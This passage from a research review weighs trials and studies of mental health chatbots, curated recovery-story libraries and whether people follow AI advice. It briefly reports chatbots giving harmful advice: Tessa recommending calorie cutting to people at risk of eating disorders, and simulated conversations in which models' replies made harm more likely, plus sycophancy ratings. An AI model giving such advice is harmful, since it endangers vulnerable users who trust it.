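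Comparing a chatbot with a waitlist can reasonably be defended, because for many people the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no treatment. The United States has on average 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Nicholas Jacobson, one of the Therabot researchers, in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The defence is weaker now that people who can't get a therapist can use ChatGPT for free, as many do. A purpose-built chatbot has to work better than ChatGPT to be worth choosing.

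### Trials with an active comparison

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta et al., 2026) compared ChatGPT with ChatMind, a chatbot built to deliver solution-focused brief therapy. In this therapy, the user describes a problem and the outcome they hope for, then looks for a small step towards it. Over three weeks, 44 people were supposed to have nine sessions with ChatMind, and 60 were supposed to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Another 43 were given neither chatbot. The ChatGPT group mostly used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

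PHQ-9 scores improved by 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than in the group that got nothing (effect sizes of 0.47 and 0.44). The two chatbots differed by 0.19 points, well within what chance would produce. Neither significantly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire. Both PHQ-9 improvements were also smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that the researchers cite as a common minimum for clinical importance.

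Either chatbot could still have a medium-sized advantage over the other in reducing depression, so the trial does not show that they are equally good. The confidence interval for the difference runs from an effect size of 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. The researchers acknowledge that they planned for a sample that could reliably detect only a very large effect. Drop-out was also heavy, and the paper reports it inconsistently. According to the text, 92 of 147 participants completed the final survey, but a table lists 76 drop-outs, which would leave only 71. People who liked AI at the start were more likely to stay, which may have made both chatbots look more effective than they were.

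*AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) tested Limbic Care, an app that delivers personalised cognitive behavioural therapy materials through a chatbot. The trial randomly assigned 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to use either the app or PDF workbooks for six weeks. People used the app 2.4 times as often as the workbooks and for 3.8 times as long, but symptoms improved by similar amounts overall in both groups. People who used the app's personalised features improved more in anxiety and well-being, but they chose to use those features and might have done well anyway.

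The table sets these comparisons beside each other. Each figure shows how much more the chatbot group improved than the comparison group.

| Chatbot | People in trial | Length | Compared with | Advantage on depression | Advantage on anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mindsurf | 1,964 | 6 months | Waiting | About 1.5 points | 0.20 standard deviations |
| Kai | 977 | 12 weeks | Waiting | 1.91 points | 2.08 points |
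| ChatMind | 147 | 3 weeks | Nothing | 2.67 points | 1.98 points, not significant |
| Kai | 977 | 12 weeks | Group therapy | 0.65 points, not significant after correction | 2.10 points |
| ChatMind | 147 | 3 weeks | ChatGPT | 0.19 points, not significant | 0.57 points, not significant |
| Limbic Care | 540 | 6 weeks | PDF workbooks | Similar overall improvement | Similar overall improvement |

Chatbots lowered depression scores by roughly 1.5 to 2.7 points compared with no treatment, but most of that advantage disappeared when they were compared with an alternative. The exception is Kai's effect on anxiety, which was as large compared with group therapy as with the waitlist. But the average anxiety score in group therapy rose from 7.47 to 8.65, almost exactly as it did on the waitlist. So Kai did better than a therapy that helped with depression in this trial but not with anxiety. A comparison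 with a therapy known to work on anxiety would be much more convincing.

Even these trials don't control for participants' expectations, because participants knew what they were getting. *Safety and User Experience*, a trial of Woebot, shows how researchers can avoid this problem.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a double-blind trial in which 160 adults used either a generative or a rule-based version of Woebot. Both groups could expect the same benefit, so a difference between them would have to come from the software. The trial lasted only two weeks and had no follow-up, so it was too short to show a lasting effect.

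### What the pooled trials add

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials of generative chatbots and found an average effect size of 0.30 overall and 0.49 for depression alone. The estimates for anxiety, stress and negative mood were also positive, but none was statistically significant.

Effects vary widely around the average. The confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the average, runs from 0.004 to 0.59. The prediction interval, which describes the likely range of the true effect in a new but similar setting, runs from −0.85 to 1.67. The pooled result is therefore compatible with the next chatbot doing considerable harm or working better than most therapies.

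One reason is that the trials had little in common. In one, surgical patients asked ChatGPT about their anaesthetic. In others, students practised spoken English with a chatbot and researchers measured their anxiety. An average across these trials and the Therabot trial doesn't describe the effect of any particular kind of support. The paper also gives a total of 6,314 participants, but the sample sizes it lists for the 14 trials add up to 2,375. The larger figure probably counts many people more than once.

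The researchers tested three possible explanations for the variation:

- **Social or task-oriented design.** Chatbots built mainly for conversation and emotional support had effects 0.78 larger than those built for a specific task, the only significant difference of the three.
- **Human assistance.** Trials in which a person introduced the chatbot or guided its use had somewhat smaller effects than self-guided ones, but the difference was not significant.
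- **Comparison group.** Effects were 0.20 larger when the control group got nothing than when it got an alternative. This is the direction one would expect, but with a standard error of 0.25 the true difference could be zero or much larger.

The finding about social chatbots is tentative because it comes from comparing different trials. Other differences between those trials, such as the participants or the outcome measured, could explain it.

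The quality of the evidence was poor. Zhang and colleagues judged five of the 14 trials to be at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other nine, including those of Therabot and Limbic Care. They also found signs that significant results were more likely to be published. Correcting for this raised the estimated effect from 0.41 to 0.54, although such corrections normally lower it. The corrected estimate was also far less certain, so it isn't much help. Their search ended in March 2025, before the papers on Kai, ChatMind and Mindsurf were published. The Mexican trial has nearly as many participants as all 14 trials combined, and its result of 0.29 is close to the pooled average. I would give it more weight than the pooled result.

 

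### How chatbots compare with human comfort

Trials that compare a chatbot with a waitlist can't show whether it comforts people as well as another person would. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies with 1,233 participants, in which researchers at Manchester and Durham compared single replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with replies that other participants had written. The replies responded to everyday upsets, such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house.

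For anger and fear, people found the AI's messages more supportive than human-written ones, and felt better after reading the AI's. For sadness, the two worked equally well. Nobody told participants who had written each message. Many guessed correctly, but this did not seem to make the AI's messages less helpful.

Messages with specific suggestions, such as a breathing technique or a practical next step, improved how people felt, whether a human or an AI had written them. Adding or removing phrases that validated the person's feelings made no difference. This suggests that advice is a large part of what people get from these systems, so its quality matters more than a sympathetic tone.

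These were ordinary irritations, though, and the human writers were neither therapists nor friends of the reader. A message that calms someone about a messy kitchen may do nothing for a person who has been depressed for a year. Sarah Walker of Durham University, one of the researchers, also points out that a person who suggests a walk will often go too.

### Who took part, who watched and who paid

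Most of these trials left out some of the people for whom bad advice would be most dangerous. McFadyen and colleagues excluded anyone who considered themselves at risk of harming themselves or others, according to a copy of the trial's registry record on Syfrah. They also excluded people who were in therapy, had recently changed their psychiatric medication or drank ten or more units of alcohol a week. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders or a current therapist. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and most of their participants were not looking for help.

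Angelucci and colleagues set a minimum level of distress but no maximum, so their results are more informative about severely distressed people. But they studied only women who answered an advertisement and were comfortable with apps. None of this evidence covers people in a psychotic or manic episode.

Supervision varied widely. Licensed clinicians reviewed Kai conversations that software had flagged for signs of acute distress. The company behind Mindsurf used a similar system and had mental health professionals read a sample of anonymised conversations. ChatMind automatically referred users to helplines if they mentioned self-harm. The ChatGPT group had only ChatGPT's built-in protections. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, but few were likely in a small group of mostly healthy volunteers over three weeks.

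Several of the researchers had a stake in the result. Dartmouth built Therabot, tested it and funded the work. McFadyen and colleagues worked for Limbic. Kuta had worked on ChatMind at the company that owns it, although public grants funded the trial and researchers with no ties to the company analysed the data. The Agency Fund paid for the Mexican trial, whose researchers declared no conflicts of interest. The Limbic and ChatMind results are more believable because they disappointed the companies involved. Dartmouth's stake doesn't make the Therabot finding wrong, but it is a good reason for independent teams to repeat the trial.

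### Dependence and other help

The main outcomes in the trials of Therabot, Kai, ChatMind and Limbic Care were symptoms, well-being, satisfaction and use, not emotional dependence or use of other help. Three of the four excluded people who were already in therapy or psychiatric treatment, so those three could not have detected anyone giving it up for a chatbot. The researchers also did not score whether participants followed good advice and ignored bad advice. The trials therefore provide evidence on whether the advice helps, which is the first premise of the case for safe support, but almost none on overreliance or dependence.

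Some results that the researchers present as successes could also be signs of dependence. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students spent about 124 minutes a week with the chatbot, twice as long as the least lonely, and lonelier students also saw larger reductions in anxiety. Three quarters of Kai users wanted to carry on after the trial. Kai may have reached the students who most needed company, or some may have been starting to rely on it in place of people. A short questionnaire on dependence at the end would have helped to tell these possibilities apart. The length of trials is also a problem, since dependence can take months to develop. Trials among university students have lasted from about 7 days to 16 weeks, according to *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion among university students*.

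The Mexican trial is the exception on use of other mental health care. Angelucci and colleagues found that women with the app were 35% more likely to report seeing a psychologist, psychiatrist or therapist in the past 30 days. The difference averaged about 5 percentage points, growing from 3 after one month to 8 after six. The increase came mainly from women with moderate or severe distress. They also felt less isolated. The extra therapy explained at most 5% of the improvement in mental health, so the app seems to have helped directly as well as prompting some women to see a professional.

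The benefit also did not depend on continued use. In the first week, 82% of the women with access opened the app, but only about 10% still used it after six months, and on average they used it for four hours in total. Angelucci and colleagues randomly gave half of these women three extra months of access. They used the app more but did not feel any better as a result. Shoshani and colleagues found that students who sent Kai more messages improved more, but those students chose how much to write, so the randomized result from Mexico is stronger evidence.

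Most of the women evidently learned something useful and then stopped using the app, rather than becoming dependent on it. The few who kept using it may have become dependent, but the researchers did not measure whether they could cope without it. Mindsurf's agent is also limited to mental health and directs users to exercises. A general-purpose chatbot that will talk about anything for as long as the user likes could affect therapy and friendships quite differently.

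## Advice selected from what people have written

Mindsurf worked partly by sending women to exercises that people had recorded in advance. Some services go further and use AI only to select content, so everything a user reads or hears comes from a person. This makes it much easier to keep dangerous advice away from users. It is less clear whether users benefit as much from selected advice as from generated advice, or whether they are any better at judging it.

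### How a system picks the next suggestion

The best-documented example is Narrative Experiences Online (NEON), a website that researchers at the University of Nottingham built to share recorded stories of recovery from mental health problems. *The Implementation of Recommender Systems for Mental Health Recovery Narratives* (Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site chooses a story. A service that offers exercises or short messages could follow the same steps.

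1. People build a library. NEON opened with 348 stories and grew to about 660, in text, audio, video and pictures. The team left out fiction and anything with detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour, such as specific self-harm techniques, according to *The mechanisms and processes of connection*. Researchers then coded each story on 77 features, including its tone, its turning points and who was telling it.
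2. The user fills in a profile, with some personal details, the formats they like and any content they want to avoid, such as violence.
3. Algorithms predict how the user would rate each story they haven't seen, and the site shows the one with the highest prediction.
4. The user says how hopeful the story left them feeling, from "less hopeful than before" (scored −1) to "much more hopeful" (scored 2). The algorithms use this rating in later predictions.

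NEON predicts ratings in two ways. Content-based filtering looks for stories that resemble ones the user rated highly. In its simplest form, the prediction is an average of the user's past ratings that gives more weight to similar stories:

predicted rating = sum of (similarity × past rating) / sum of similarities

Suppose a user gave a rating of 2 to a story about panic attacks at work and 0 to one about bereavement. If a new story has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.3 to the second, its predicted rating is (0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 0) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 1.5. Collaborative filtering uses other people's ratings instead. It can recommend a story because that story gave hope to people with similar profiles or tastes, even if it has little in common with anything the user has liked.

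A scripted chatbot uses simpler rules, like the one in the earlier example that opened a lesson on sleep after a mood rating.

### Bad choices instead of bad writing

When a language model writes the advice, any reply can contain a mistake nobody has seen before. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) took 18 real cases in which chatbots had contributed to serious harm and generated 2,160 variations on them. They ran simulated conversations with four models, and a fifth model judged that 37% of the replies made harm more likely. That isn't the rate in ordinary use, because every scenario was based on a case that had ended badly, and the judge saw each reply without the conversation before it. But the study gives an idea of how many ways a model can go wrong with people in serious trouble.

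In a curated service, someone can read every item beforehand and remove the harmful ones. The remaining danger is showing a person an item that is wrong for them. Suppose a person with bipolar disorder writes that they have stopped taking lithium and feel wonderful. A general-purpose chatbot might congratulate them. A curated service can't do that, but it might show them a cheerful story by someone who came off medication and had no regrets. The story could be true and harmless to most readers, so it would pass any review of the library.

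The NEON team ran into this problem before their trials began. *Recorded Mental Health Recovery Narratives as a Resource* (Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues, 2021) concluded that no story is likely to help everyone, because parts that help some people are harmful to others. A narrator's achievements can give one listener hope and make another feel inadequate. The team's earlier review had also found that some people copied harmful behaviour from stories about recovery from eating disorders. The team decided that choosing stories carefully was not enough, so they added content warnings, let users block stories and put an "I'm upset" button on every page.

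A recommender also tends to keep showing items that people have already rated, because it learns only from those, and they then collect more ratings. By the end of the NEON trials, more than 40% of the stories had no ratings. The site's button for a random story reduces this problem, but only when people use it.

### Woebot, Wysa and Tessa

Woebot and Wysa were for years the best-known curated mental health services. Their early versions used lines that people had written, although users experienced the services as conversations. According to *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a Woebot session usually lasted five to ten minutes and began with a question about mood, followed by a guided conversation based on cognitive behavioural therapy.

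The first randomised trial of Woebot, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, compared the chatbot with written information among college students for two weeks. Depression fell among students who used Woebot, most of whom did so nearly every day. The researchers had also expected a larger fall in anxiety, but did not find one. The trial was very short and provides little evidence about people with a serious illness.

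This evidence is now mostly of historical interest. Woebot Health closed the app in 2025, and by then its own researchers had tested a version with generative AI (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and User Experience*).

A scripted chatbot can change without its users knowing, as Tessa did. Researchers wrote Tessa's replies for a programme to prevent eating disorders, and the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered it to the public. In 2023 users reported that Tessa had advised them to cut calories and weigh themselves regularly. This is ordinary diet advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took the chatbot down. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative AI to it, and NEDA said it had not approved the change.

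The experts who approved Tessa's script had never seen the replies that caused the trouble. Users couldn't have known this, since the chatbot's name, charity and purpose hadn't changed. A promise that experts have approved the advice is reliable only if the software can't write its own, even after every update.

### Two trials of recovery stories

The NEON trials are the largest test of curated material in this area. Both gave half of the participants immediate access to recorded recovery stories and the other half access after a year, while everyone continued with their usual care. The main measure was a quality-of-life score from 1 to 7. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of online recorded recovery narratives* (Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues) reports the trial among people with mental health problems other than psychosis. A paper with almost the same title (Slade, Rennick-Egglestone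 and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial among people who had experienced psychosis in the past five years.

| | No recent psychosis | Recent psychosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,023 | 739 |
| Gain in quality of life after a year (95% confidence interval) | 0.13 (0.01 to 0.26) | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) |
| Median number of stories requested, among those who opened any | 3 | 4 |
| Ratings of "less hopeful than before" | 11% | 9% |
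| Serious adverse events related to the trial | 1 | 0 |
| Cost per extra year of life in full health | £12,526 | £110,501 |

The people without psychosis had gained a little after a year, at a cost the National Health Service would normally accept. But the gain was only about half the smallest difference the researchers considered important. There was no significant gain after one week or twelve weeks, and it would be surprising if three stories improved people's lives a year later but not before. Participants also reported more meaning in life, but no significant improvement in distress or in hope, which the recommender was meant to increase.

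Missing data make the result even less certain. After a year, 54% of people with access did not answer the quality-of-life questions, compared with 36% of those waiting. Slade and colleagues calculated that the gain would no longer be significant if the missing people in the access group had scored just over 1% lower than those who answered. People who felt worse may well have been less likely to reply.

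The two confidence intervals overlap so much that the true effect of stories could be the same in both groups. In the psychosis trial, people who found at least one story that made them "much more hopeful" had a clearly better quality of life at the end than the control group. But people who can find hope in a stranger's story may be the ones who would have recovered anyway, and Slade and colleagues present this comparison only as an idea for further research.

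Serious harm was rare. One person without psychosis became very distressed by a story and stopped using the site. However, the researchers did not monitor less serious harm, and people reported a loss of hope in about one rating in ten. Some of them may have felt better the next day, but even a carefully checked library regularly upsets people.

Neither trial shows whether the algorithms chose stories well. People could also browse the stories or ask for a random one, and the recommender supplied only 44% of the stories people requested in the psychosis trial and 37% in the trial of people without psychosis. It also predicted hope ratings poorly. Among people without psychosis, its three algorithms missed the actual rating by an average of 0.64 to 0.69 points on a scale with four steps. Always guessing "no change" would have missed by an average of 0.66, based on the ratings in Slade and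 colleagues' evaluation. In the psychosis trial, the algorithms did slightly better than the best constant guess, with errors of 0.65 to 0.69 compared with 0.72.

The likely reason is a lack of data. The typical rated story had only two or three ratings, whereas a shop or film service can use millions. A mental health service with a few thousand users may do as well by asking people what they want to read about. To find out, researchers would have to give some people recommended stories and others random ones from the same library, then compare how they did.

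The Limbic Care trial in the previous section found something similar for exercises. People used personalised material much more than PDF workbooks, but on average they felt no better for it.

### Reddit's best advice against a chatbot's

Curation also has a drawback if people write worse advice than AI does. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Gives Advice*, using posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. Reddit users vote on replies, so the top reply is already a kind of curated advice.

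The researchers took 50 posts and collected four replies to each: the one with the most votes, another that ranked highly, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5. They recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors, personal trainers and human resources staff. Each person read two posts and their replies without knowing who had written the replies. They rated each reply on qualities such as clarity, warmth and likely effectiveness, then ranked each post's four replies from best to worst.

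GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ranked clearly above the Reddit replies. The gap grew when raters judged which advice would do the most good over the next few months. GPT-4o scored slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, although the difference in their rankings could be due to chance. Raters often recognised that the AI replies were written by AI but still preferred them.

The forum posts were old enough that the models might have seen some of them in training. To check, three of the researchers rated replies to 20 newer posts, and GPT-4o again scored higher than the top Reddit reply. This is only mildly reassuring because the raters knew what the study was about.

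A second study tested whether AI could improve what people had written. For 25 of the posts, a language model wrote two edited versions each of the top Reddit reply and GPT-4o's reply. For one version, it looked for gaps and filled them on its own, and for the other, it followed suggestions from raters in the first study. A new group of 49 raters then compared the four edited replies.

Raters ranked the Reddit reply that AI had edited without the experts' suggestions first overall, just ahead of GPT-4o's reply edited the same way. For long-term benefit, both versions of GPT-4o's reply ranked highest. Editing with the experts' suggestions made replies less sycophantic, but raters did not reliably prefer the result. The Reddit reply with expert-guided edits came last in both rankings, though raters were least likely to think AI wrote it.

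Kumar and colleagues conclude that AI can unobtrusively polish human advice until it competes with advice from AI, but the lengths of the replies suggest otherwise. The original Reddit replies averaged 113 words. After AI edited them on its own, they averaged 317, even though it was told to make minimal changes. A reply that has almost tripled in length contains a lot of material that no person wrote, so it hardly counts as curated advice. With expert guidance, the editing was light and the replies stayed at about 120 words, but those replies ranked last.

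It's hard to say whether the experts' suggestions or the shorter length caused this. The model had to keep the expert-guided replies close to their original length, while the other edits could run longer. Raters may have preferred longer, more thorough answers. The second study also left out the unedited replies, so it can't directly show how much any of the editing helped.

These results are better evidence of what looks like good advice than of what helps. The raters weren't the people with the problem, nobody followed the advice, and the researchers did not check whether it was safe. They had also removed posts about crises and self-harm, leaving posts about everyday struggles with discipline. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

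Some evidence suggests that people prefer human advice about crises. *Young people find comfort in AI-generated responses* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2024) describes a study in which 622 people aged 18 to 24 judged replies without knowing their source. They liked AI's replies about relationships and physical health, but when a message was about suicidal thoughts, they strongly preferred the human reply. The case for a library of human advice may therefore be strongest for crises, which Kumar and colleagues did not study.

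### When people know who wrote it

In real life people usually know whether they are reading a chatbot's answer or a professional's. Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad (2026), in *AI aversion*, studied 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21 to test how much this matters. Each participant read two mental health questions from ung.no, a public service where health professionals answer young people's questions. Each question came with one answer from a professional and one from ChatGPT. About half of the participants saw labels showing who wrote each answer.

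| Whose answers participants recommended | Without labels | With labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's | 39% | 24% |
| Both equally | 34% | 31% |
| The health professional's | 27% | 46% |

Without labels, participants also rated ChatGPT's answers higher for clarity, relevance, usefulness and making the person feel heard. With labels, the professionals' answers scored higher on making the person feel heard, and the other differences were too small to be sure of. So the labels changed which answer people would recommend much more than how useful they found the answers. Of the participants who saw labels, 24% said one reason to recommend an answer was that a health professional had written it.

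The comparison was a little unfair to the professionals, because ung.no does not allow them to give healthcare recommendations, while ChatGPT had no such rule. The researchers also left out questions about suicide, eating disorders and sexual abuse. Participants judged answers to other people's questions, and someone desperate for an answer to their own question might care less about who wrote it.

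Brandtzaeg and colleagues suggest that this wariness may put some young people off useful help, but may also protect them from relying too much on AI. It could do both, and the study can't show which effect matters more because nobody checked whether the answers were good. A label that lowers people's trust in all of a chatbot's answers will make them follow less bad advice, but also less good advice. In the example of 100 suggestions, it would make people more like Beth, who ignores everything, than like Carla, who can tell good advice from bad.

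### Fewer bad suggestions, but not better judgement

The labels in the Norwegian study raise a concern about curated services. If people trust advice more because a professional wrote it, they may also check it less. The main danger in a curated service is that sound advice reaches the wrong person. Relying on the professional is reasonable for judging whether advice is sound in general, but not whether it suits a particular reader, because the professional never knew who would read it.

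The number of times people follow bad advice depends on both the service and its users:

unsound suggestions followed = suggestions seen × share that are unsound for the user × overreliance rate

Curation reduces the share of suggestions that are unsound. It doesn't directly reduce the overreliance rate, which is how often users follow unsound suggestions, and could raise it. As an invented example, suppose 10% of a chatbot's suggestions are unsound and users follow half of those, so they follow 5 unsound suggestions out of every 100 they receive. If only 2% of a curated service's suggestions are unsound, but users trust it enough to follow 90% of those, they follow about 2 out of every 100. A curated service can therefore make people safer while making them less critical.

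That safety depends on the library staying as good as people think it is. If the curated service quietly adds generated replies, as happened with Tessa, the share of unsound suggestions could rise. At 10%, users who still follow 90% of all suggestions would follow 9 unsound ones in every 100 they receive. They would then be worse off than the chatbot's users, who had some doubts about its advice.

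Curated services may also carry less risk of emotional dependence. Most people in the NEON trials looked at a handful of stories, and stories don't respond to the user. But the trials did not measure dependence, and a scripted chatbot with a name and a friendly manner might encourage it more than a library of stories does.

On current evidence, curation lowers the risk of bad content, but there is no good evidence that it reduces overreliance. The trials did not record whether people acted on material that was wrong for them. Researchers could test this fairly safely with an unsuitable but harmless suggestion, such as a tip about talking to their manager for someone who has said they are self-employed. They could present it to some people as a chatbot's reply and to others as an item from a professionally approved library, then compare how many in each group notice that it doesn't fit.

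## Whether people follow AI advice and whether it does them good

Trials of AI support rarely record whether people act on the advice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a trial that did. Most participants said they had followed a general-purpose chatbot's personal advice, but a few weeks later they felt no better than people who had only chatted with it about their hobbies. Nearly all the advice was sound, so the trial provides little evidence about how people respond to bad advice. Other researchers have deliberately given people wrong advice, and participants followed much of it.

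### The UK trial

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults who broadly matched the census. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions to help them settle on one problem. Most then discussed the problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A randomly chosen control group talked to the same model about a hobby or interest instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported how they felt and whether they had followed the advice.

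The researchers also varied three things about the chatbot that gave personal advice:

- whether its instructions put extra emphasis on safety
- whether they told it to recommend specific, concrete actions or to advise in general terms
- whether it could see the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

This made eight versions of the chatbot (2 × 2 × 2). The researchers assigned people to versions at random, so they could estimate the effect of each feature by comparing everyone whose chatbot had it with everyone whose chatbot didn't.

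| Group | Said they followed the advice |
| --- | --- |
| Personal advice, all eight versions | 75.6% |
| Chatbot had personal information | 77.7% |
| Chatbot had no personal information | 73.6% |
| People who rated their problem as very severe | About 62% |
| Hobbies (control) | 59.5% |

GPT-4o also gave the control group suggestions, and 59.5% of that group said they had acted on its advice. Much of the main result of 75.6% may therefore reflect a general willingness to try a chatbot's ideas, or to say that one has.

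Personal information made people about four percentage points more likely to follow the advice, while the other two features made no reliable difference. People followed health advice about eight percentage points more often than career advice. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow the advice. The age difference is a concern because young people are the heaviest users.

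Many people use a chatbot repeatedly, which could change how they treat its advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants became slightly more willing to take its advice with each session. Unlike in the UK trial, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice on the first day. The researchers suggest that the personalisation may have seemed intrusive. But one of the two personalised versions had no information about the user yet on that day, so the wording of its instructions may be the cause instead. The trials also measured different things. Akbulut and colleagues asked about willingness straight after each conversation, while the UK researchers asked weeks later what people had done.

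### What people say and what they do

Luettgau and colleagues had to rely on what participants reported, and some may have misremembered or given the answer that sounded better. The main measure also counted people who would have done the same thing without the advice.

People can think highly of advice that doesn't change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with no one. Participants rated the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to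 chance.

The chatbot may have had little effect because it adapted its advice to the user. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. A donation is very different from a personal problem, and the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, the experiment gives good reason to suspect that the 75.6% overstates how often GPT-4o's advice changed what people did.

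### No lasting gain in well-being

Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, physical symptoms and social life into one well-being score. Right after the twenty-minute conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. This is unsurprising, since problems are less pleasant to talk about. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and well-being in both groups had roughly returned to its starting level.

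People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Following suggestions may help people whatever the subject, but it is at least as likely that people who were ready to make changes would have felt better anyway.

Some people can get worse even when the average doesn't, so the researchers also looked at individuals. They used the PHQ-2 and GAD-2, two-question versions of the depression and anxiety questionnaires described earlier. In every condition, about 6–8% of participants moved into the range that suggests a clinical problem, and a similar share worsened by at least two points. Some people get worse in any three weeks, and the similar rates across conditions suggest that personal advice did not add many more. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how many would have got worse without one.

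The UK study also had no untreated group, so it shows only that advice on a personal problem did no more for well-being than a friendly chat, which might itself have helped a little. A single conversation was unlikely to change much among ordinary adults, many of whom had little distress to relieve. The trials that found benefits, such as those of Therabot and Mindsurf, recruited people with symptoms and gave them weeks or months of access. The UK result is therefore compatible with those findings, but the study's setup is closer to how most people use chatbots for advice.

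AI advice can also be compared with thinking a problem through alone. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. They may have lost direction or had sensible second thoughts about a bad plan.

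### The filter behind the low rate of harm

In the UK trial, a second, smaller model checked each of GPT-4o's replies before participants saw it. The researchers had trained this model on more than 6,000 examples of advice rated by clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors. If it flagged a reply as potentially harmful, GPT-4o wrote a new one.

After the trial, the researchers read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one of these messages. Telling GPT-4o to put more emphasis on safety did not reduce the rate.

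These figures are reassuring about everyday questions, but they could be too low. The researchers reviewed only the replies that the filter had flagged, so they did not count any harmful advice it missed. The experts who rated the training examples also often disagreed about how harmful a piece of advice was.

The result does not carry over to ordinary chatbots, which may not have a filter like this one, or to people in crisis, because the participants mostly brought fairly low-stakes problems. The risk also grows with longer use. If each reply had an independent 0.09% chance of being harmful, a person who received 200 replies would have about a one in six chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

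### Whether following high-stakes advice is overreliance

Luettgau and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the stakes of the main advice in each conversation, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. More than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes, about the same rate as for low-stakes advice. The researchers see this as a possible safety problem because people don't seem to become more careful when the stakes are higher.

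Following high-stakes AI advice is evidence of overreliance only if a substantial share of that advice is wrong. In this trial almost none of it was, so following nearly all of it could have been the right decision. The filter had removed the replies it judged harmful, and the researchers found no sign that harmful advice was more common when stakes were high.

High stakes alone aren't a reason to follow less advice. In the earlier example of 90 sound suggestions in 100, following everything beat ignoring everything unless a bad suggestion did more than nine times as much harm as a good one did good. With 99 sound suggestions in 100, the threshold is 99 times. Higher stakes can increase both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice. A suggestion to see a doctor about a lump has very high stakes, but following it needlessly takes only a morning. A suggestion to stop taking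 lithium also has high stakes, and following it could be disastrous. A person with good judgement would treat these suggestions very differently, and a single score for stakes can't show whether they did.

The researchers' concern is still reasonable. Participants couldn't know how good the advice was, and some may have followed it without thinking and been lucky. If all 100 suggestions in the earlier example had been sound, they wouldn't have tested Carla's ability to spot bad advice. For the same reason, the UK trial can't measure participants' overreliance rate, though it does show that people are willing to act on a chatbot's advice about serious matters, which would be dangerous if the advice were bad.

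### If the harmful advice had got through

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a million people each had a conversation like those in the trial, but without the filter. If 0.96% of them received harmful advice and 75.6% of those followed it, the number affected would be:

1,000,000 × 0.0096 × 0.756 ≈ 7,300 people

This is a hypothetical figure that depends on several assumptions:

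- Each person has one 20-minute conversation. Regular users would see more harmful advice.
- The chatbot gives harmful advice as often as GPT-4o did. That model is now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.
- The harmful suggestion is among those the person acts on. Conversations usually contain several suggestions, so someone could follow most of the advice and skip the dangerous part.
- People follow harmful advice as often as sound advice.

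The figure also counts people who act on potentially harmful advice but might come to no harm. It is based on only 22 participants, so chance alone could plausibly put it anywhere from about 4,500 to 11,000. If people followed harmful advice half as often as sound advice, the estimate would fall to about 3,600. Researchers can test whether people follow the two kinds of advice equally often.

### When the advice is wrong

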